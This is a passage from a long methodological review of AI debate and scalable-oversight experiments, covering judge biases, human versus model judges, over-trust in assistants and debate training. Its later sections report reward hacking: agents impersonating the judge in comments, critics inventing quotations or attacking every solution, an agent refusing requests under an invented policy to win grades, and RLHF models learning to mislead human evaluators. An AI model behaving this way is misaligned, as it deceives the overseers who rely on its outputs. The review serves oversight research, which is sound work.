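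When a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, its score depends on how the two verdicts are combined. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that knows the right answer for 40% of the pairs and otherwise picks whichever answer comes first would score 70% if its scores in the two orders were averaged, but 40% under the *JudgeBench* rule. A judge that guesses at random each time, without the option of a tie, would score 25% under that rule. *JudgeBench* nevertheless compares its judges with a guessing rate of 50%, which makes some weak judges look worse than guessing when they aren't.

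Judges may also prefer longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues set their word limit partly for this reason. Debaters told to stay within a limit can still write different amounts, so experimenters should count the words and check whether the judge is more accurate when the honest debater wrote more.

A judge's preference for its own model family can't favour either answer in a debate between two copies of one model, but it can distort a ranking of debaters from different developers. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both answers in each pair from GPT-4o. This introduced a different bias, because they could use only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which are the questions that confuse GPT-4o itself. When they built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while four other judges lost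 between one and seven points. A judge may therefore be at an unusual disadvantage when it marks its own model's answers.

Missing verdicts are easy to overlook. When Elasky and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20B simpler instructions, the share of debate verdicts that their software could read fell from over 99% to 87%, and macro-F1 fell by 5.5 points. Some of that loss apparently came from formatting. If 13% of a judge's verdicts are missing and 80% of the rest are correct, its accuracy on all questions could be anywhere from 70% to 83%.

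Elasky and colleagues compared protocols only on questions with valid results under every protocol, which excluded fewer than 5% of the questions in each dataset. This keeps the comparison fair, but the results don't cover the excluded questions, which may be the longest or hardest. Refusals by agents should be counted separately, because if a debater refuses to defend a false answer, the judge will probably pick the true one, and debate gets credit for a case in which nobody tried to deceive the judge.

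### One gain under two prompts

The judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of questions. For programming problems, the original instructions from Elasky and colleagues told the judge to trace an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to reject a program only with a concrete failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The researchers then removed all four instructions and re-judged the same transcripts from the larger Qwen pair, using both the usual 35B judge and the 122B judge from the earlier comparison. The table gives macro-F1.

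| What the judge saw | 35B, original | 35B, simpler | 122B, original | 122B, simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Open consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Debate's gain over consultancy | 14.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

With the 35B judge, the simpler instructions cut debate's gain over consultancy from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mostly because the original instructions had lowered consultancy's score. No significance test could have detected this, because such tests account only for chance in which questions were sampled. The same is true of the original interval of 10.5 to 17.8, which is why the new gain can fall well outside it. With the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the remaining gain of 1.9 points was not significant.

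Elasky and colleagues suspect that the sceptical passages led the judge to overrule correct programs, but the error rates they report suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. In consultancy, the judge wrongly rejected only 3.5% of all solutions under the original instructions. Avoiding all of those errors would have raised macro-F1 to about 73, short of the 77.4 reached under the simpler instructions, so the judge must also have accepted fewer wrong programs. Perhaps the demand for a failing input and the advice to lean towards "correct" had made it too lenient, and did less harm in debate because the critic often supplied the failing input. Removing the passages one at a time would show which of them affected the score.

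Simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 under every protocol, so they are not better in general. Debate still made no significant difference for that pair. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so nobody knows how much the Gemini and Opus gains depend on wording. Experimenters should write several versions of the instructions, choose between them on separate questions, and put as much effort into the baseline's version as into debate's.

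### Reading transcripts

Scores measure how often a protocol fails, and reading transcripts can show why. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates each from PrOntoQA and TruthfulQA. The judge made logical errors in 11 of the PrOntoQA debates, which suggests using a better judge. Six of the TruthfulQA debates had ambiguous questions, which should be replaced with clearer ones. With only 12 debates from each dataset, the true share could be anywhere from 65% to 99% for logical errors and from 25% to 75% for ambiguous questions. Ambiguous questions may also be common in successful debates, which Kenton and colleagues didn't read. Reading a sample of those would show whether ambiguity makes failure more likely.

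It helps to start with the questions on which two protocols led to different verdicts, because the average error rate can stay stable even when many verdicts change. When Elasky and colleagues added rebuttals to the debates judged by Qwen3-4B, the judge became more lenient but no more accurate, as 104 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance and 28 changed the other way, while the error rate moved by only 0.2 points.

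This kind of search also led the researchers to test simpler instructions. They read cases in which the judge had accepted a correct program after a single critique but rejected it after the full debate. In one case, the proposer and the critic agreed that the program was correct. The judge wrote that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevents that. The judge then traced one example twice and got two different wrong results.

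A model can review far more transcripts than a person, but its labels need checking. For the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus reviewer read about 20 cases each of right acceptances, wrong acceptances, right rejections and wrong rejections. Sampling alone gives the resulting percentages margins of 10 to 13 points. The questionnaire also differed by group, which revealed whether the verdict was right and may have made the reviewer more likely to label the reasoning behind a wrong verdict an excuse. The reviewer came from the same family as one of the judges, Opus 4.5, and reported that this judge had done its own checking in 98% to 100% of its correct verdicts. People could label a random subset, without knowing the outcome or the judge's name, to test whether the questionnaire or the shared family biased the reviewer's labels.

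### What to disclose

Elasky and colleagues released their instructions, settings, stored outputs and analysis scripts, which lets others recalculate their results without paying for new debates. To reproduce a ranking of protocols, readers need the following:

- the exact version of every model, the dates of the runs, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the full instructions for each role under each protocol, including the versions that the experimenters tried and dropped
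- the questions, the answer key, the source of the wrong answers, and every excluded question with the reason
- what each participant could see, the number of rounds and drafts, the word limits, and the cost of each protocol
- the order of the answers, and the rule for combining repeated or contradictory verdicts
- separate counts of questions, source texts, debates per question, subjects and model pairings
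- the number of refusals, unreadable verdicts and missing verdicts under each protocol, and how the experimenters scored them
- each verdict with its question number, so that readers can run paired tests and calculate other scores
- an interval for every difference, the unit that the test resampled, and a list of all comparisons, marking those planned in advance
- the transcripts, the way the experimenters chose which ones to read, the reviewer's questionnaire, and how often a second reviewer agreed

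## Checking model judges against human judges

Most of the results in the last few sections come from model judges, which Kenton and colleagues describe as "stand-ins for human judges". But scalable oversight is usually meant to keep people in charge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists good human input among the conditions debate needs to work. A model judge that ranks protocols in the same order as people do is good enough for choosing a protocol. To predict which arguments will fool people, it also has to fail on the same questions as they do.

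### People judging people

The study by Michael and colleagues, which hid the stories from the judge, is the main source on how human judges behave with skilled debaters. All 19 participants worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of practice in legal argument. They took turns as debaters and judges. The study used questions that most readers had answered wrong when given 45 seconds with the story, but that everyone with unlimited time had answered correctly.

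The accuracies given earlier, 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy, come from 154 debates and 96 consultancies (p = 0.04 for the difference). The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. Judges varied a lot in skill, and the two best made no mistakes in 36 debates. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the same judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They did better when the GPT-4 consultant was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to spot.

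Michael and colleagues then read every session that a judge got wrong. Their percentages imply 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each case changes a percentage by about four points. A judge's error in one session can have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
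| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence from the consultant | – | 52% |

Model judges in a typical benchmark can't make some of these mistakes. For example, a model that reads a fixed three-round transcript can't stop too early. Conversely, the model judges in Kenton and colleagues' study failed on PrOntoQA mostly through slips in simple logic, which don't appear in this table. Improving a protocol by studying the errors of one kind of judge may therefore do little to help the other kind.

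These judges were also unusual. They wrote debates themselves, so they knew the tricks debaters use, and they learned the right answer after every session. The stories were fiction, so the judges had no opinions to defend.

### People and models on the same topics

Khan and colleagues hid the stories from both human and model judges, and debate helped both. Carro and colleagues used no hidden text and got a different result. For each of their ten topics, they wrote ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false statement. One topic was whether anyone has built aircraft that fly faster than sound, and one of its questions was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded some research and gave up.

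In five experiments with 507 people, each participant judged a single session. Participants first chose between two general statements about the topic. The researchers labeled those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the rest "erroneous". Participants then chose between the two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading three rounds and passing an attention check, they answered again. When one group was much larger than the other, the researchers randomly dropped some of its responses.

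Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group of 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The table compares the debate group with the five larger model judges, which also answered before and after. It leaves out the smaller open models, which come later.

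| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's change was significant (p = 0.044, compared with 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 4's fall). The last two columns, calculated from the published counts of changed verdicts, make the contrast in the paper's title between people, who correct their judgments, and weaker models, which don't, look much smaller. GPT-4o corrected nearly as large a share of its errors as people did, and changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy slipped only because it started with few errors and many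 right answers. A judge that changed its verdicts at GPT-4o's rates but started at 41.3% would have finished at about 56%, close to the human result. At Claude Sonnet 4's rates, it would have reached 47%.

This calculation is rough because each model corrected only 5 to 13 answers and saw every debate twice, with the arguments in both orders. The questions a strong model gets wrong are probably also harder than those a lay person gets wrong. Still, the starting point explains much of the difference, and Carro and colleagues say their models had little room to improve.

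The human result is also uncertain, because a final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. After the sessions, the debate group was nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but with groups this small, only a gap of about 21 points would be likely to reach significance. How people changed their answers is better evidence for debate. People who read a debate abandoned 11% of their right answers and 35% of their wrong ones. In consultancies, people abandoned 44% and 41%, so they changed their minds often but no more readily when they were wrong.

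Three small open models did badly as judges. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each lost about ten points, though those two drops were not statistically significant. Much of the poor performance came from position bias. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that debate misleads weak judges, when the judge was largely picking the argument it read first.

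### Real beliefs and assigned ones

To give the models more room to improve, Carro and colleagues also told them to hold either the true or the false general belief. The models then started near 50% correct on average. After debates, GPT-4o rose significantly from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. The other three barely changed. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given, so its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one.

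A model that keeps its assigned belief may only be following instructions. Its instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these demands may conflict. Assigned beliefs were also more consistent than real ones. The general belief matched the answer to the narrower question 87% of the time in models and 67% in people.

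For the open models, the researchers tried adding demographic details to the prompt and altering the model's internal activity to keep it close to a character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. With altered activity alone, answers matched the intended belief only 58% of the time. With all the methods combined, they matched 79% of the time. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy in any open model under any of these methods.

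Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views, for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They screened 650 people and recruited 68 as judges, 34 who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The judges ruled on 121 factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. The judges could question GPT-4o between rounds.

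| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to consultants, who talked mainstream judges out of many right answers. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge ended with the right answer only 39.5% of the time. The difference between the groups is uncertain. The interaction between belief and protocol was not significant (p = 0.13) in a model that accounted for repeated sessions by the same person, and the 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they carry less information than 896 independent sessions would.

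Rahman and colleagues then gave the same sessions to model judges. GPT-4o with no persona reached the correct verdict in 69.8% of debates, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%, but it agreed with the human verdict in only 67.9% of them. Two judges with those accuracies and independent errors would agree 58% of the time, so GPT-4o and the human judges score about 0.24 on the 0-to-1 measure of shared errors described earlier.

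Giving each model judge a persona, based on the demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs of a participant, didn't fix this. After debates, the judges' accuracy rose to 78.5%, eight points above the participants', and agreement fell to 66.1%. In consultancies, personas did raise agreement, from 52.2% to 64.7%. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced models. That may be true, but judges that are much more accurate than the human participants have failed as substitutes for them.

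### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. The members of their human voting panels never met. After the experiments, the researchers sorted 216 participants who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant under both voting methods (p = 0.028).

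Most of that gain came from the debate, which raised the same people's individual accuracy by 13 points. Discussing the debate afterward had no significant effect on accuracy. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes in a chat room, accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was also not a significant change.

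Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with assigned beliefs, gained little accuracy from voting (50.5% to 53.8%). When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those with the true belief gave in more often than those with the false one. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels also had varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

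Voting only cancels out errors that judges don't share. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from its five best small judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. Three small models that make the same mistakes are a poor substitute for a jury, especially a human one.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Human judges have their own failing, too much trust in the assistant, which assigned consultancy can hide. Unlike an assigned consultant, a real assistant is usually right, so trusting it works well until it makes a mistake. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia et al.) suggests that this trust explains part of the early success of sandwiching.

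Recchia and his co-authors reanalyzed the conversations that Bowman and colleagues collected in 2022. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. The researchers suspect that people answered by themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this. But the strategy would have been enough to reach the accuracy participants achieved with the model. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 57.2% on four-option questions, as participants did alone. If they took the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 65.6% of those questions, they would score about 80%. Participants with the model actually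 scored 75.4%.

On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. Participants had no time to read the story, so they rarely knew the answer already, and the strategy can't explain their gains there.

The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could chat with it answered 69% correctly, which was significantly lower. Those who also read one argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

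The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and gave another probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written for that question.

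Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19), so participants were no more accurate after their research than if they had accepted every answer. Even when GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after doing their research, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided," one participant wrote. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. The list was part of the problem, since experts thought only 39% of its points were likely to lead a lay person towards the error.

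Neither experiment tested a debate of several rounds. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, study debate itself in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

### Where to spend human judgements

Model judges are good enough to narrow down the options. An experimenter can use them to compare word limits, numbers of rounds and wordings of the instructions, and then test the best two protocols with human judges. If the accuracies are 65% and 75%, comparing the two takes about 325 people per protocol, with each person judging one session. At 11 minutes a session, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues, and £17 an hour, roughly what Carro and colleagues paid for debates, testing both protocols would cost about £2,000 before fees.

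The comparison with open consultancy most needs human judges. *Confirmation bias* reported no known published test in which people using an oversight protocol did better than people who only heard a frontier model argue for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues measured their gains over open consultancy only with model judges. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a human version could keep the reading short by showing programmers a solution with one critique.

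Results about model judges' confidence also need checking against people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. Claude judges with an assigned false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a second judge could work with people and fail with such models, or the reverse.

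People's prior knowledge matters for all of these tests. The following routine combines the methods of the studies above with a control group, which those studies lacked.

1. Before showing anything else, ask for an answer and a probability on the exact question. A belief about the general topic is a poor substitute.
2. Ask how familiar participants are with the subject and how often they expect the AI to be right.
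3. If participants will see the agent's answer, ask for a new probability straight afterwards, before any arguments or research. This separates deference from the effect of the protocol.
4. Ask again at the end, and reveal the correct answers only after the last session.
5. Have a control group answer twice with an unrelated text in between, because some people change their minds without any help.
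6. Give the same transcripts to the model judge, in both orders, and compare its verdicts with people's question by question.

Experimenters should report accuracy separately for people who started with the right general belief and those who started with the wrong one, because average accuracy depends on the proportion of each. Carro and colleagues had about equal numbers of each in their debate group and found a gain of 16 points. If 80% had started with the right belief, the same subgroup results would give a gain of about 12 points, from 53% to 65%.

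## Testing whether results hold once agents are trained

In most of the debates described so far, the models were only following instructions. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train agents, and training can change the outcome in two ways. First, a model told to defend a false answer may do it badly, but a model rewarded for persuading the judge will tend to get better at it. Second, training tries huge numbers of answers on the same judge and reinforces those that score well, including those that do so because of the judge's mistakes. An agent that raises its reward by exploiting such mistakes instead of doing the task better is said to be *reward hacking*.

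### Lying on request

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer, then had them debate. All four were more persuasive when defending their own views. However, when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which view the model held, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the models may have argued equally well for both sides. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side in 84.5% of simultaneous debates on a given question, whoever was arguing, which suggests it had opinions of its own. If the judge's opinions usually matched the debaters', the debaters would win more often when defending their own views, regardless of how well they argued.

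Kenton and colleagues found clearer signs of clumsiness in their 2026 study of debate training, in which they told an agent to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Before training, the agent made inexplicable leaps in its solutions and sometimes revealed its instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Training can make a model better at deceiving people even when no one intends it to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model on QuALITY questions, using a reward model that imitated people's verdicts. Human evaluators then had three minutes to check each answer against the story. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it, although the model's accuracy barely changed. In a programming experiment, this share rose by 18.3 percentage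 points. The trained model wrote less readable programs, and its faulty ones passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to run.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead as an unintended result of training. A safeguard could therefore pass a benchmark built on prompted or planted deception and still fail against deception that emerges in training.

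As with the faulty checkers described earlier, a judge's accuracy before agents are trained against it is a poor predictor of its reliability afterward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen judges to imitate the grades of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained agents against each judge. A 14B judge that graded immediately, using a list of grading criteria, had an agreement score of 0.90 with the larger model. Agents trained against this judge learned to get high grades from it while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. A 4B judge that reasoned before grading had a lower agreement score, 0.86, but agents trained against it eventually got very high grades from gpt-oss-120b as well.

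When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that one agent, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. GPT-4.1 was also fooled, and preferred the agent's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. A stronger model's judgments therefore can't replace an answer key for checking whether training has worked.

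### Selecting the best of many answers

Training runs are expensive, so some experimenters use *best-of-N* selection instead. The agent writes N answers, and a program keeps the one the judge scores highest. Khan and colleagues used a version of this in 2024 to make debaters more persuasive. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment applied it to both sides of a proposer-critic debate.

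For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged every combination. Without rebuttals, the calculation works backwards from the critic's move. Out of *m* randomly drawn critiques of a solution, the critic uses the one that lowers the judge's score most, and the average result over many such draws becomes the solution's score. The proposer then draws *n* solutions and submits the one with the highest score. If the pool contains *N* solutions, the chance that it submits the one ranked *r*, counting from the worst, is

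(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the proposer submits the top solution 18% of the time, compared with 2% if it picks at random. The experimenters can vary *n* and *m* separately without generating anything new, and use the answer key to check whether the submitted solutions become more accurate. But the full set of answers takes more than 52,000 model calls and costs about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

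Without a critic, selection raised the judge's approval on programming problems while accuracy fell, which is reward hacking, but it raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programming problems and on formal proofs in the language Lean. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no difference on any task. According to a follow-up comment on the post, much of the benefit may have come from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques.

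One published example shows that this kind of selection can favour a critique that reaches the right verdict with wrong arithmetic. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. The right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other end. A weak critique also gave 6 for this case and reported no fault. A strong critique gave 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after the weak critique and 0% after the strong one. Arcadia Alignment describes the strong critique as successfully computing a counterexample, although its answer of 4 was also incorrect.

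Best-of-N sampling can only select behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. If a trick that fools the judge appears in one answer in 10,000, a pool of 50 will contain it about 0.5% of the time. A model in training can find the trick over many thousands of attempts and then use it on every question. In this experiment, the judge also had to give its verdict in a single word. Because the debaters couldn't reason privately, critics raised objections that they then had to withdraw.

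### Training with and without a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the earliest successful training test. The experimenters assigned each agent an answer to defend, about a story the judge couldn't see. The judge became four percentage points more accurate after an 8B Llama model had trained as a debater, but training the model as a consultant brought no such improvement. The experimenters had to train the judge first, because an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Because they assigned the answers, they couldn't test whether training improves the answers an agent chooses itself.

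Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026, using mathematics problems similar to those in a difficult American school competition. The agent was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each debate ran as follows:

1. The proposer reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique of limited length.
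3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes accept it, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
4. The training algorithm updates the shared model in both roles. The judge stays frozen.
5. The researchers compare the solutions and verdicts with the answer key, but the key has no influence on the rewards.

The baseline was the same procedure without a critic, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Another run based rewards directly on the answer key to show roughly how well the agent could do with a perfect judge.

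The judge alone solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The agent started slightly below that but quickly overtook the judge during training. An experimenter who compared their solo scores before training would have seen no gap in the agent's favour, and might have rejected a pairing that turned out to be informative.

Without a critic, the agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews coefficient, which is zero when its verdicts are no better than guesses, fell steadily. The agent had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did so in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

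With a critic, the Matthews coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.74% compared with 72.63% for the baseline. Training on the answer key reached 77.30%. With that score as the ceiling, debate's performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage makes a two-point gain sound more impressive, and small errors can change it considerably because the denominator is small. The ceiling comes from a single training run. If its true value were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

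The researchers rightly consider the steadier accuracy more important than the higher peak. They could locate the baseline's peak only because they had an answer key. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training, and could easily end up with a model that performs much worse than it did at its peak. Performance gap recovered is calculated from the peaks, so it doesn't reflect this advantage of debate.

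### Rewards override instructions

In most runs, the researchers told the critic to tell the truth and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against every solution. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. An experiment that tested only the prompted critic would have missed this change.

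The agent instructed to give wrong answers also learned to ignore that instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of an agent with normal instructions. Presumably it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop so readily.

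They also tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge. Using the answer key, they rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate run showed that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

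### Word limits and weaker judges

Debate didn't prevent reward hacking by itself. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long messages. Kenton and colleagues then limited messages to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for anything longer. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They think debate training will usually lead to reward hacking unless the rules restrain the players. However, a critic can't always explain a subtle error in 150 words.

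In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge then lost accuracy fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the proposer could also answer the critique. An agent trained with the weakened judge and this rebuttal became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique.

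In the transcripts with the weak judge, however, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the proposer used capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, so the rebuttal turn seems to have helped.

Kenton et al. and Arcadia Alignment disagree about whether the critic needs to learn. In best-of-N selection, a random critique worked about as well as the most damaging one. In preliminary training runs, results with a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer learned were similar to or worse than results with no critic. Both findings could be correct, because best-of-N chooses among ordinary solutions, which an ordinary critic can handle, while a proposer in training can find whatever the fixed critic misses and repeat it.

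### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic also became better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it first called a solution correct and then attacked it in the last message of the debate, when the proposer could no longer reply.

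A proposer can still improve under a judge whose verdicts are too unreliable to use directly, as long as correct solutions earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If the critic became persuasive enough to get every solution rejected, that difference in reward would disappear.

Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy. Qwen3-30B, the model Wells and colleagues trained, could already solve most of the problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones. To leave room for improvement, they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Gemini study, both solving and criticising were still difficult, so the agent had more to gain from learning either skill. But when nearly all solutions are correct, a critic that has to oppose them can win mainly by making things up.

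The word limit is another possible explanation, since Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic dominate without one. The studies also used different judges and training methods, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Speaking last probably helps a critic. In the sequential debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the judge strongly favoured the second speaker in every pairing but one. But the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment, where the judge still performed well, so this advantage alone can't explain the failure.

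### Planting known flaws in the judge

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) used a simple program as the judge and built known flaws into it. With a real model as judge, experimenters learn about its weaknesses only when an agent exploits them. The agent, a small Llama 2 model, played a version of the word-guessing game Codenames. It saw six good words and four bad ones and had to give a one-word clue. A fixed guesser then picked words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words the guesser picked.

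A lazy judge ignored two of the good words when it estimated this score, and a negligent judge ignored two of the bad ones. A biased judge looked at every word but underestimated how similar two bad words were to the clue. The experimenters compared three protocols. In the first, the judge estimated the score alone. In consultancy, the agent listed the words its clue was meant to suggest, so the judge no longer had to search through the good words. In the third, a critic also named bad words that the guesser might pick first, so the judge no longer had to search through those either.

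In some runs, the agent earned extra reward for clues that the flawed judge rated higher than a flawless judge would. These runs tested whether a protocol would withstand an agent with a direct incentive to deceive.

| Protocol and judge | True score | True score with incentive to deceive | Judge correct | Judge correct with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
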